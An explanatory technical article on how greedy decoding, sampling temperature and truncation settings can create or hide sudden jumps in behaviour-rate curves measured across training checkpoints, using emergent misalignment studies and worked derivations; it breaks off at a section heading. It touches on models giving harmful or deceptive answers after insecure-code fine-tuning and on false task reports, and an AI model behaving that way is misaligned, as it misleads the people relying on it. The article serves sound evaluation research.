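# Temperature sweeps as a test for cliffs that decoding creates in behaviour-rate curves

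## What is a behaviour-rate curve, and how can decoding put a cliff in it?

A behaviour-rate curve shows how often a language model produces a defined kind of output, such as a refusal or a line of insecure code, at successive points in its training. Researchers use these curves to find out when a behaviour appears and how quickly. The curve's shape depends on both the model and decoding, the procedure that turns the model's token probabilities into text, and some decoding rules can make a gradual change look sudden. A temperature sweep tests for this by repeating the measurement at several sampling temperatures and comparing the resulting curves with the probability the model assigns to the behaviour when given the text instead of generating it. No published study appears to run the whole test across the checkpoints of a training run, so the evidence comes from studies that did parts of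 it.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model (trains a finished model further on a narrower set of data) and saves a copy, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps. The team gives every checkpoint the same 200 prompts and counts the outputs that show the behaviour. It counts none at any checkpoint through step 400, then 200 at step 450. A model whose probability of the behaviour had climbed steadily from the start of training could produce exactly this record. The jump therefore doesn't establish that something sudden happened inside the model between steps 400 and 450, and a search of the training data from that stretch may not turn up a cause.

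The behaviour rate is the share of sampled outputs, over a fixed set of prompts, that show a defined behaviour. An onset curve plots this rate against training steps or another control variable, such as model size or the share of some kind of data in the training mix. A cliff is a rise in the curve that is steep relative to the range of the control variable studied. The onset point is the first checkpoint at which the rate passes a stated low level, 5% by default. The midpoint is the checkpoint at which it passes 50%, and the width is the number of steps over which it climbs from 10% to 90%. In the team's record, the onset point and midpoint both fall on step 450, and the width is at most 50 steps.

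Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measured a real curve of this kind in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and looked for emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful or deceptive answers to prompts that have nothing to do with code. They saved checkpoints roughly every five steps in a run of about 40 steps, drew three completions at a temperature of 1 for each of 240 prompts, and used another model to grade each completion from 0 to 10. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, the gap in average grades between the version trained on insecure code and a copy trained on secure code stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. The curve has the flat stretch and sudden rise at issue, but the gap is not a rate from 0 to 100%, so the curve has no midpoint in the sense above.

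### How scores become a token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the sampling temperature, which divides every logit before the conversion to probabilities. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A lower T moves probability towards the top token, and a higher T spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support system with four possible next tokens, which stand for four actions: looking up the order (logit 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) and denying the request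 (−1.0). At T = 1 their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities but never their order.

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are often easier to work with than the probability p. With only two candidate tokens, the log-odds at T = 1 are the difference between their logits. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a lead of 2 logits gives the leading token a probability of about 88%.

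The decoder then either samples a token at random according to the probabilities or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again. Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as T goes to 0. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal note that software with a "temperature 0" setting usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding. Typical default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0 (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*), but greedy decoding remains attractive for evaluations because it makes results easier to repeat.

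Many systems also truncate the distribution, which means they remove unlikely tokens before they draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In the support example at T = 1, top-k with k = 2 keeps only the lookup and the escalation. Top-p at 0.95 keeps three tokens, because the first two add up to only 84%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 puts the cut-off at 3.2% and keeps the same three. All three settings remove denying the request, which has a probability of 1.9%. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

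Truncation matters for behaviour rates at the low end. If a behaviour depends on a token whose probability is below the cut-off, its measured rate is exactly zero, however many outputs one draws. With two candidate tokens, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 both place the cut-off at about 5%, which is also the usual level for the onset point. As La Rosa explains, top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, whereas top-p and min-p keep different ones when they act after the temperature scaling, so a careless sweep may change the set of available tokens as well as the temperature.

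### The cliff that greedy decoding makes

Suppose one choice between two tokens decides whether an output shows the behaviour. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable token, so raising the probability of the behaviour's token from 49% to 51% raises the behaviour's rate from 0% to 100%.

The team's record from the opening example follows directly. Let the log-odds of the behaviour rise by 1 every 100 steps, in a straight line, and reach zero at step 420. Let every prompt behave alike. These are invented numbers, chosen so that nothing sudden happens in the model at any step:

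| Training step | Model's probability of the behaviour | Expected rate, sampling at T = 1 | Rate, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| 200 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 300 | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| 400 | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 450 | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| 500 | 69% | 69% | 100% |
| 600 | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| 700 | 94% | 94% | 100% |

For the same checkpoints, sampling at T = 1 puts the onset point at step 150 with a width of about 440 steps, while greedy decoding puts it at step 450 with a width below 50 steps. Someone who saw only the greedy column would date the onset 300 steps too late and would have no warning of the behaviour at step 400, when the model already gave it a probability of 45%.

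At any one checkpoint, the log-odds of the behaviour differ across real prompts, and the size of that difference is the prompt spread. Under greedy decoding, each prompt still switches from never producing the behaviour to always producing it, but the prompts switch at different checkpoints, so the combined curve rises in small steps. The curve has a clean cliff from 0 to 100% only when the prompt spread is small.

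The same threshold appears in work on compressed models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares two ways of storing a model at lower precision, one that disturbs the attention cache (the model's working memory of earlier tokens) and one that disturbs the weights. Under greedy decoding, they changed about 40% and 42.8% of tokens respectively, surprisingly similar rates for such different disturbances. The proposed explanation is that a greedy token flips only when the change in its logits exceeds the gap between the top two candidates, typically 1 to 3 logits in mathematics and code. This hypothesis concerns compression, but the same arithmetic applies to training. If there are only two candidates and the gap is 2 logits, the runner-up has a probability of about 12%. Training can raise that to just under 50% without changing any greedy output.

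### Four sources of an apparent jump

A cliff can have causes other than decoding. The simplest is that the model's probability of the behaviour jumps from one checkpoint to the next, in which case sampling at T = 1 with enough outputs would show the jump too. But a jump in probability can come from a smooth change in the logits, because softmax is itself a curve with flat ends and a steep middle. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned small models on ten sentences in which the right word competed with a near-synonym, such as "shame" with "guilt". They tracked a score built from the token probabilities and saw sharp jumps. Some jumps persisted when they froze the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and they traced these jumps to softmax. The logit gap between the two words grew smoothly, but the probabilities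 moved little until the gap reached the steep part of the curve. Ten hand-picked sentences are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, and the study did not vary decoding, but it gives a good reason to plot log-odds next to probabilities before concluding that a model changed abruptly.

A pass/fail score can create a cliff after the text has been generated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example in which an underlying score grows in proportion to the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark result is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so the result jumps while the score rises gradually. The same can happen in a behaviour study if a grader marks each output from 0 to 10 and the researchers count everything below 3 as harmful. A drift in the typical grade from 3.5 to 2.5 could then move most of the outputs into the harmful category. Because this threshold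 is the same at every temperature, a sweep may well miss it, and the remedy is to look at the grades themselves. Zhao also warns that an average over easy and hard items can look flat and then rise, even when the change within each group is easy to understand.

Too few samples can also make a curve look steeper than it is. If the true rate is 1%, a team that draws 100 independent outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no instances of the behaviour, and it needs about 300 outputs to bring that chance down to 5%. Checkpoints with rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% can therefore all appear to have a rate of zero, and the curve then seems to rise from zero later and more abruptly than it does. Repeated outputs for one prompt help less than the same number spread over many prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly criticise the original test for emergent misalignment, which had little statistical power because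 it used only eight questions. The measured rate also depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Those eight questions were chosen after the fact because they brought out interesting behaviour, and on 48 questions fixed in advance the misalignment rate was 6% instead of 20%.

Several of these causes can affect the same curve. If a study decodes greedily, grades pass or fail and uses 20 prompts, each of those three choices can create an artificial cliff, and the curve may also have a real one.

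### The idea behind the test

A model with fixed weights has the same logits whenever it is given the same text. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding as a layer on top of these logits, in which each rule chooses a distribution over the next token. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on the token with the highest logit, while sampling spreads it out. Temperature acts only in that layer. So if a team measures an onset curve twice with the same checkpoints, prompts and grader, changing only the temperature, any difference beyond sampling noise comes from decoding. If a cliff appears under greedy decoding but becomes a gradual slope at T = 1, the decoding rule made it steep. If it stays steep at T = 1, the next possible causes to check are the model, the behaviour score and the sample size.

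Measuring teacher-forced probability makes the comparison firmer because it involves no sampling. This is the probability a model assigns to a given text when someone feeds it that text token by token. A researcher can supply text that shows the behaviour and read off its probability, without waiting for the behaviour to appear in an output. This works as well at 0.1% as at 60%, whereas counting outputs is weakest at low rates such as 0.1%.

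The argument about logits has two qualifications. First, it holds only for a fixed piece of text. Once two runs have picked different tokens, their later logits will differ too. Decoding still started the divergence, but in a long output the divergence becomes hard to trace. Second, token probabilities can shift slightly before sampling. Hydari and Iqbal list batch composition, numerical precision and changes of model version among the causes, so "the same weights" is a safer claim on a team's own machines than through a company's interface.

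The question behind the test comes from a dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the reported jumps were a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing metrics. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point that remains when checkpoints are scored by the probability of the correct answer, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims a genuine reorganisation during training, visible in several continuous measures at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness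 as contested. This dispute is mostly about the metric, which is applied to finished text or to probabilities. A temperature sweep applies the same doubt to an earlier step, the decoding rule that produced the text.

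## How does temperature reshape the curve when one token decides?

A single token can largely decide whether a behaviour occurs. A reply that opens with "Sorry" usually becomes a refusal and one that opens with "Sure" usually doesn't, so the probability of the opening word nearly determines the behaviour rate. For these behaviours, the softmax formula predicts the onset curve at every temperature, and the prediction depends on what produced the cliff. The formula fits less well when a behaviour takes many tokens to appear, and teacher-forced probability becomes more useful.

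The derivations below are original. They apply the formula to invented training curves, so none of the step numbers is a published measurement. The rates are expected rates, without sampling noise. Unless stated otherwise, the logit of the behaviour's token rises by 0.01 per step relative to its rival's, and the two are equal at step 600.

### Two candidate tokens

Suppose the decoder has only two candidates, the behaviour's token and one rival. Let z be the log-odds of the behaviour at T = 1, that is, the difference between the two logits. Dividing both logits by T divides z by T as well, so

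rate = σ(z / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes 50% at x = 0. The rate reaches a level p when z = T × ln(p / (1 − p)). It reaches 5% at z = −2.94T, so the onset point is 294T steps before step 600. It reaches 10% at z = −2.20T and 90% at z = +2.20T, so the width is 439T steps.

| Temperature | Onset point (5%) | Midpoint (50%) | Width (10% to 90%) |
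|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 306 | step 600 | 439 steps |
| 0.5 | step 453 | step 600 | 220 steps |
| 0.2 | step 541 | step 600 | 88 steps |
| Greedy | step 600 | step 600 | 0 steps |

All four rows describe the same model. When decoding alone makes the cliff and there are only two candidates, lowering the temperature shrinks the width proportionally. The midpoint doesn't move, because two equal logits are still equal after division by any T.

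Multiplying the log-odds of the measured rate by T recovers z at any temperature above zero. At step 500, for example, z is −1, and the rate is 27% at T = 1 and 12% at T = 0.5. The log-odds of these rates are about −1 and −2, and multiplying each by its temperature gives about −1. A greedy rate of 0% is not enough to recover z, because every negative z produces that rate.

Raschka, who writes on machine learning, explains that T = 0.5 has the same effect as squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two tokens, this squares the odds. A behaviour with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 81, or a rate of 1.2%. Lower temperatures therefore reduce the rate of a rare behaviour much more than that of a common one.

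Temperatures above 1 widen the rise. At T = 2 its width is 879 steps, twice the width at T = 1, which samples from the model's own distribution. A high enough temperature will flatten any rise, so a gradual curve at T = 2 is poor evidence that the model changed gradually, and T = 1 is the better reference.

At low temperatures, checkpoint spacing limits what a team can see. If the team saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, it can't tell a width of 40 steps from a width of zero, and in this example every temperature below about 0.11 produces a width under 50 steps. vLLM, a program for running language models, switches to greedy decoding only when the temperature is below 0.00001. It still samples at 0.01, but the curve would be 4 steps wide and would look the same as a greedy one at any realistic checkpoint spacing.

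### Many ways to show a behaviour, or many ways to avoid it

A real vocabulary offers more than one rival. Suppose a refusal always begins with "Sorry", while a helpful answer can begin with any of N words that have equal logits. Let d be the lead of "Sorry" over each of these words, so that d now rises by 0.01 per step and reaches zero at step 600. The rivals add N equal terms to the denominator of the softmax formula:

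rate = exp(d / T) / (exp(d / T) + N) = σ((d − T ln N) / T)

The rate passes 50% when d = T ln N. With N = 20 rivals, ln N is about 3, so the midpoint falls at step 900 for T = 1, step 750 for T = 0.5 and step 600 under greedy decoding. The widths are the same as with two tokens.

The midpoint moves because greedy decoding picks "Sorry" as soon as it is more probable than any single rival, while sampling at T = 1 produces it in half the outputs only once its probability matches that of all 20 rivals combined. Just after step 600, "Sorry" has a probability of 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and greedy decoding already produces a refusal every time. An evaluator who looked only at greedy outputs would conclude that the model always refuses, although about 95% of samples at T = 1 would be helpful.

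The shift reverses when the behaviour has many forms and the alternative has one. Suppose 20 equally likely words can open a harmful answer, and only "Sorry" opens a refusal. Let d be the lead of each harmful opening over "Sorry". The midpoint is at d = −T ln 20, which is step 300 for T = 1, step 450 for T = 0.5 and step 600 under greedy decoding. Just before step 600, the model gives harmful openings a combined probability of about 95%, but greedy decoding produces none. The onset point moves even further, from step 6 for T = 1 to step 303 for T = 0.5.

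If the midpoint comes later as the temperature rises, the alternatives are therefore spread over more tokens than the behaviour is. If it comes earlier, the behaviour is spread over more tokens, and greedy tests understate it. The second pattern is more worrying for safety testing, because a model can be likely to misbehave even when its most likely next token is harmless.

The size of the midpoint's shift with temperature gives a rough count of the rivals. In the earlier example of a refusal with 20 rivals, the midpoints would be at step 750 for T = 0.5 and step 900 for T = 1. A straight line through them has a slope of 300 steps per unit of temperature and meets T = 0 at step 600, where greedy decoding switches. The width of 439 steps at T = 1 corresponds to a rise of 0.01 logits per step, so 300 steps correspond to 3 logits, and exp(3) is about 20. If the behaviour has M forms and the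 alternative has N, the calculation gives only the ratio N/M.

The same ratio also sets the height at which the curves cross. At step 600, d / T is zero at every temperature above zero, so all the sampled curves pass through M / (M + N). That height is 50% with one token on each side, 4.8% with one token that shows the behaviour and 20 rivals, and 95% with 20 tokens that show it and one rival.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also defines the probability that a response has some property as the sum of the probabilities of all complete responses that have it. It uses the model's raw next-token distributions, so an onset curve measured at T = 1 without truncation estimates this sum, averaged over the prompts. A greedy curve doesn't, because greedy decoding follows one path and ignores the probabilities of all the others.

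#### When the rivals are unequal

The formula assumes that all rivals have equal logits. If their logits differ, replace N with an effective number of rivals, the sum of exp(−g / T) over all rivals, where g is how far each rival's logit is below the best rival's. The best rival counts as 1, and the others count as fractions that grow with temperature. Ji and colleagues use an example with three tokens whose logits are 3, 2 and 0. If these three are the rivals, their effective number is 1.42 at T = 1 and 1.14 at T = 0.5. To reach a rate of 50%, the behaviour's token then needs a logit of 3.35 at T = 1, 3.06 at T = 0.5, and anything above 3 under greedy decoding. If that logit rises by 0.01 per step, the midpoint moves by only 35 steps between greedy decoding and T = 1, which many sweeps would miss.

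Above T = 1, the rest of the vocabulary starts to matter. If 100,000 unrelated tokens are each 15 logits below the best one, their combined weight at T = 1 is about 3% of the best token's. At T = 2, it is 55 times the best token's weight, and more than 98% of draws would be nonsense. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in practice. Once the temperature exceeded 2, noise tokens made up over 90% of the result with top-k, top-p and min-p, which are meant to remove such tokens. A behaviour rate that falls at high temperatures may therefore mean only that the outputs have stopped making sense.

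### Prompts that switch at different times

So far every prompt has behaved alike. Now suppose that each prompt has two candidate tokens, and that at a given checkpoint the log-odds of the behaviour are normally distributed across prompts, with mean μ and standard deviation s (the prompt spread). Suppose also that μ rises by 0.01 per step and crosses zero at step 600.

Greedy decoding produces the behaviour on every prompt whose log-odds are above zero. The rate is therefore the share of a normal distribution that lies above zero:

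greedy rate = Φ(μ / s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. At temperature T, each prompt contributes σ(z / T) instead of 0 or 1, and the rate is the average of these contributions. This average of a logistic function over a normal distribution has no simple exact formula, but a good approximation takes two steps.

The first step is to replace the logistic function with a cumulative normal curve of nearly the same shape. In *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009) found that a single scaling factor of 1.702 brings the two curves closest together, with a largest gap of 0.0095, or just under one percentage point. So σ(z / T) is close to Φ(z / 1.7T).

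The second step takes the average, and here an exact result is available. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it under the name of the probit identity: averaging a cumulative normal curve over a normal distribution gives another cumulative normal curve, only wider. One can see why by treating Φ(z / 1.7T) as the chance that random normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.7T stays below z. The prompt's log-odds vary with standard deviation s, the noise varies independently, and the variances of independent normal variables add up. The result is

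rate at temperature T ≈ Φ(μ / √(s² + (1.7T)²))

Prompt spread and temperature both widen the curve, and they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. The larger one dominates. Since the normal distribution has 80% of its area within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean, the width in steps is 2.56 × √(s² + (1.7T)²) / 0.01:

| Prompt spread (logits) | Width, greedy | Width, T = 0.5 | Width, T = 1 |
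|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 steps | 253 steps | 455 steps |
| 2 | 513 steps | 557 steps | 673 steps |
| 4 | 1,025 steps | 1,048 steps | 1,114 steps |

With a spread of 4 logits, the curve at T = 1 is about 9% wider than the greedy curve, and the two would be hard to tell apart with a few hundred outputs per checkpoint. With a spread of 0.5 logits, the T = 1 curve is 3.5 times as wide as the greedy one. A varied prompt set therefore largely prevents greedy decoding from creating cliffs in the total curve, but it also makes a sudden change on any single prompt harder to see there.

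Squaring the formula for the width gives a constant times (s² + 2.9T²), so a plot of squared width against squared temperature is a straight line. Its height at T = 0 comes from the prompts and its slope from decoding. In the middle row of the table, the widths 557 and 673 have squares of about 310,000 and 453,000, at squared temperatures of 0.25 and 1. The line through these points has a slope of about 190,000 and a height of about 263,000 at T = 0. The greedy width is the square root of 263,000, or 513, and the prompt spread is 1.7 × √(263,000 / 190,000), or 2 logits. A team can predict the greedy curve from two sampled curves this way and then check the prediction.

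#### How much the approximation matters

This approximation has several versions, because the logistic and normal curves can be matched in different ways. Crooks (2007), in *Logistic approximation to the logistic-normal integral*, matches their slopes at the centre, which gives 1.60 in place of 1.7, and then converts the answer back into a logistic curve. He puts the largest error below 0.02. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings of normal variables*, matches variances instead, which gives 1.81. The choice between these constants is too small to change the conclusions. They make the T = 1 curve between 8% and 10% wider than the greedy one for a spread of 4, and between 3.3 and 3.8 times as wide for a spread of 0.5.

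The approximation is less accurate at low rates. Bowling and colleagues point out that the logistic distribution has longer tails than the normal, so the approximation shows rare behaviours appearing too late. With identical prompts at T = 1, the rate reaches 1% at step 140 under the exact formula and at step 204 under the approximation. For a rate of 0.1%, the gap grows to about 165 steps. The straight-line plot is suitable for widths and midpoints, but a team that cares about the first rare instances should use a computer to average σ(z / T) over its actual prompts. *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (2026) works out the terms of a series for the mean, which can be used for more precise calculations by hand.

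*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) uses the same approximation to average a classifier's output over uncertainty about its logits. The integral is the same, with uncertainty in place of prompt spread. The paper also notes that the average has no closed form for a softmax over several classes. The approximation still applies to N equal rivals, because they only shift the log-odds by T ln N, and the rate becomes Φ((μ − T ln N) / √(s² + (1.7T)²)). If the rivals are unequal and vary from prompt to prompt, simulation is the practical way to get a prediction.

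#### When the prompts are lopsided

A normal distribution is symmetrical, so the midpoint stays at step 600 at every temperature. With a lopsided prompt set, the midpoint can shift. Suppose 70% of the prompts have log-odds of z and the other 30% lag 5 logits behind. Under greedy decoding, the rate jumps to 70% at step 600, which is the midpoint, and stays there for 500 steps before jumping to 100%. The midpoint moves to step 646 at T = 0.5 and step 688 at T = 1, because the easy prompts must reach a rate of about 71% to make up for the difficult ones.

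Identical prompts with 2.4 equal rivals would produce almost exactly the same midpoints, so a shift in the midpoint can't by itself distinguish a behaviour with few forms from a prompt set with a minority of prompts that are harder to shift. The long plateau at 70% in the greedy curve shows that the second explanation is the right one, as does plotting the two groups of prompts separately.

### A real jump in the model

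Now suppose there are two candidate tokens, the prompts are alike, and the log-odds stay flat except for a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints at step 600. Every temperature then gives a cliff at that step. If the jump is from −6 to +6, the rate goes from 0.25% to 99.75% at T = 1, from 4.7% to 95.3% at T = 2, and from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding. In the gradual model, where the log-odds rise by 0.01 per step, the rate at T = 1 takes 439 steps to go from 10% to 90%.

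Prompt spread makes the jump more gradual but doesn't move it. With a spread of 4 logits, the greedy rate rises from 6.7% to 93.3%, and the rate at T = 1 rises from about 8% to 92%.

A smaller jump gives a less tidy picture. If the log-odds go from −1 to +1, the rate changes as follows:

| Temperature | Rate before the jump | Rate after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
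| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

This model did change suddenly, and the curves at all temperatures show the change at the correct step, but greedy decoding exaggerates its size. The behaviour was already common before step 600 and was far from universal afterwards. The curve at T = 1 stays between 10% and 90%, so it has no width in the usual sense, and the jump has to be described by the behaviour rates before and after it.

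Greedy decoding can hide a real jump as well as create a false one. If the log-odds go from −6 to −2, the rate at T = 1 rises from 0.25% to 12%, almost a fiftyfold increase. At T = 0.5 it rises from nearly zero to 1.8%, and under greedy decoding it stays at 0%.

"Jump" here means a change that happens entirely between two consecutive checkpoints. A rise of 12 logits spread evenly over 50 steps has a slope of only 0.24 logits per step, but with checkpoints 50 steps apart, it looks the same as an instantaneous change. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because it gives no information about the steps in between.

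### The cliff that truncation makes

If we add top-p truncation at 0.9 to the gradual model with two tokens, the behaviour's rate is exactly zero as long as the rival token has a probability of at least 90%, because the rival fills the allowed set alone. Once the rival's probability falls below 90%, the behaviour's token enters the set with a probability of just over 10%, and the measured rate jumps from 0 to about 10%.

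At T = 1, this happens at step 380. There is a matching jump at the top of the curve at step 820, when the behaviour's token reaches 90%, the rival drops out, and the rate goes straight to 100%. Truncation changes nothing between the two jumps. The width from 10% to 90% is still 439 steps, so measuring only the width would miss both jumps. The onset point is more sensitive and moves from step 306 to step 380. The greedy curve doesn't change, since top-p never removes the most probable token.

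What happens at other temperatures depends on whether the software applies temperature or truncation first. Its effect on a sweep is large:

| Temperature | Temperature first: leap from 0 | Truncation first: leap from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | to 10% at step 490 | to 1.2% at step 380 |
| 1 | to 10% at step 380 | to 10% at step 380 |
| 2 | to 10% at step 161 | to 25% at step 380 |

If temperature acts first, the behaviour's token always enters at a rate of 10%, but at a different step for each temperature. If truncation acts first, it works on the model's own probabilities, so the token enters at step 380 at every temperature, and temperature changes only the height of the leap. A real jump also produces a leap at the same step at every temperature, so a team that saw this pattern might well conclude that the model had changed suddenly at step 380, even though its log-odds had risen by the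 usual 0.01.

Both orders are in common use. The vLLM documentation lists temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. llama.cpp, another program for running models, applies temperature last by default. It also truncates by default, with top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05, and its default temperature is 0.8. With two tokens, these settings keep the behaviour's rate at zero until step 306, when it jumps to 2.5%. Two teams could sample the same checkpoints at the same nominal settings and get different curves because their software applies those settings in a different order.

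Raschka's example shows the effect of the first order on a longer list of tokens. Before scaling, the three most probable tokens have a combined probability of 90%. At T = 0.5, the top two reach 91.7%, so a cut-off of 0.9 now removes the third. Truncation would then remove any behaviour that depended on the third token, even though the experimenter had changed only the temperature.

Ding and colleagues make the same complaint about top-p and min-p, but in the other direction. Raising the temperature to get more variety among plausible tokens also lets implausible ones in. Their remedy, min-k, cuts the sorted logits at the steepest relative drop near the top. Dividing all the logits by T leaves the relative drops unchanged, and they use this to prove that the set of allowed tokens is the same at every temperature. They designed min-k to improve text quality and did not test it on onset curves.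 In a temperature sweep, it would keep the set constant, but it could still hold a behaviour's rate at exactly zero until the token for that behaviour cleared the cut.

More rivals can make the leap harder to recognise. Suppose the refusal has 20 equal rivals, with top-p at 0.9 and temperature applied first. Until step 600, all 20 rivals rank above "Sorry" and together have a probability above 95%, so top-p excludes it. At step 600, "Sorry" moves to the top of the ranking and its rate leaps from 0 to about 5%. The logits tie at that step whatever the temperature, so the leap stays at step 600 throughout the sweep, even though applying temperature first would normally spread the leaps out. Min-p at 0.05 compares each token only with the most probable one, so it admits "Sorry" earlier, at step 300 for T = 1. The rate there is only 0.25%, and few teams draw enough samples to notice a leap that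 small.

Truncation can also be on without the user choosing it. According to the documentation for Modular's software for running models, any setting the user leaves blank is taken from the model's configuration file, or from the program's defaults if the file doesn't specify it. In the documentation's example, the file sets top-k to 50. A user who set only the temperature would then sample from the 50 most likely tokens, and a behaviour whose token ranked 51st would have a rate of zero at every temperature in the sweep.

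## What does teacher-forced probability add, especially for longer outputs?

Many behaviours span more than one token. A line of insecure code, a false report about a finished task or a copied paragraph can run to dozens of tokens, and often no single position determines whether it appears. Teacher-forced probability still works for such behaviours, as long as a researcher can write the text down in advance.

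### How the calculation works

The researcher joins the target text to the prompt and runs the model once over the whole string. At each position, the model computes logits for the next token from everything before it. These are the same logits it would have computed if it had written the preceding tokens itself, so softmax gives the probability of the target's next token. The probability of the whole text is the product:

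P(text | prompt) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Programs usually add logarithms instead, because a product of hundreds of numbers below 1 becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

At T = 1 without truncation, P is the exact chance that a sampled output begins with these tokens. Multiplying P by the probability that the end-of-text token comes next gives the chance that the output also stops there. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, checked the calculation against real samples. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model, to generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the counts agreed with the predicted probabilities.

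One forward pass per prompt and checkpoint gives the probability of one text at every temperature in the sweep, without sampling noise. The logits at each position depend on the supplied text and not on the temperature T, so a team can store them, divide them by any T, apply softmax again and multiply the probabilities of the text's tokens. Hayes and colleagues point out that top-k and top-p also act on the finished logits, so computing rates under those settings takes little extra compute too.

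If every token in a 50-token text has a probability of 90% at T = 1 and a single rival has the other 10%, the whole text has a probability of 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use this figure in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* to show how quickly probability shrinks with length. At 100 tokens it would be 0.0027%. At T = 0.5, the same logits give the 50-token text a probability of 54%, and at T = 2 they give it a probability of less than one in a million. Greedy decoding produces the 50-token text every time, but sampling at T = 1 produces it only about once in 200 attempts.

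Truncation affects long texts more than single tokens. If even one token in a 50-token text is outside the permitted set, the product of the token probabilities is zero.

### How length delays the rise

The invented training run from the single-token cases can be extended to longer texts. Suppose a behaviour requires 20 particular tokens, with one rival at each position. Every position has the same log-odds z, which rise by 0.01 per step and reach zero at step 600. The rate is then

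rate = σ(z / T)^20

For a rate of 50%, each token needs a probability of 0.5^(1/20), or 0.966, which corresponds to log-odds of 3.34. The midpoint is therefore at z = 3.34T:

| Temperature | Onset point (5%) | Midpoint (50%) | Width (10% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 782 | step 934 | 314 steps |
| 0.5 | step 691 | step 767 | 157 steps |
| 0.2 | step 636 | step 667 | 63 steps |
| Greedy | step 600 | step 600 | 0 steps |

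At T = 1, the onset point was step 306 with one token and comes 476 steps later with 20 tokens, although each token's probability follows the same path. At step 600, when every token has reached 50%, the whole text has a probability of about one in a million. A team that drew 1,000 outputs per checkpoint would expect its first instance only around step 690. The logarithm of the teacher-forced probability shows the earlier progress, rising from −61 at step 300 to −14 at step 600.

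The rise is only somewhat narrower for longer outputs. At T = 1, its width falls from 439 steps for one token to 314 for 20 tokens and 310 for 100. The curve looks like a cliff mainly because it stays near zero for so long. It is much steeper when plotted against the probability of a single token, because the rate climbs from 10% to 90% as that probability goes from 0.89 to 0.995. A plot of exact-match accuracy against a per-token score can therefore show a sharp threshold even if nothing sudden happens during training.

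The midpoint for this 20-token text also comes later at higher temperatures, but a one-token behaviour with 28 equal rivals would have nearly the same midpoints. At T = 1 the one-token curve is wider, at 439 steps against 314 for the 20-token text, but prompt spread can hide that difference. The probabilities at each position distinguish the two cases because they show whether the behaviour depends on one contested choice or many.

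Multiplying the log-odds of the measured rate by T also no longer recovers z. At step 934, the rate is 50% at T = 1 and 97.5% at T = 0.5, so the log-odds are 0 and 3.68. Multiplying each by its temperature gives 0 and 1.84, which would be equal if the rule held. The rule still works at each position separately, which is another reason to keep the results for individual tokens.

#### When only a few tokens are in doubt

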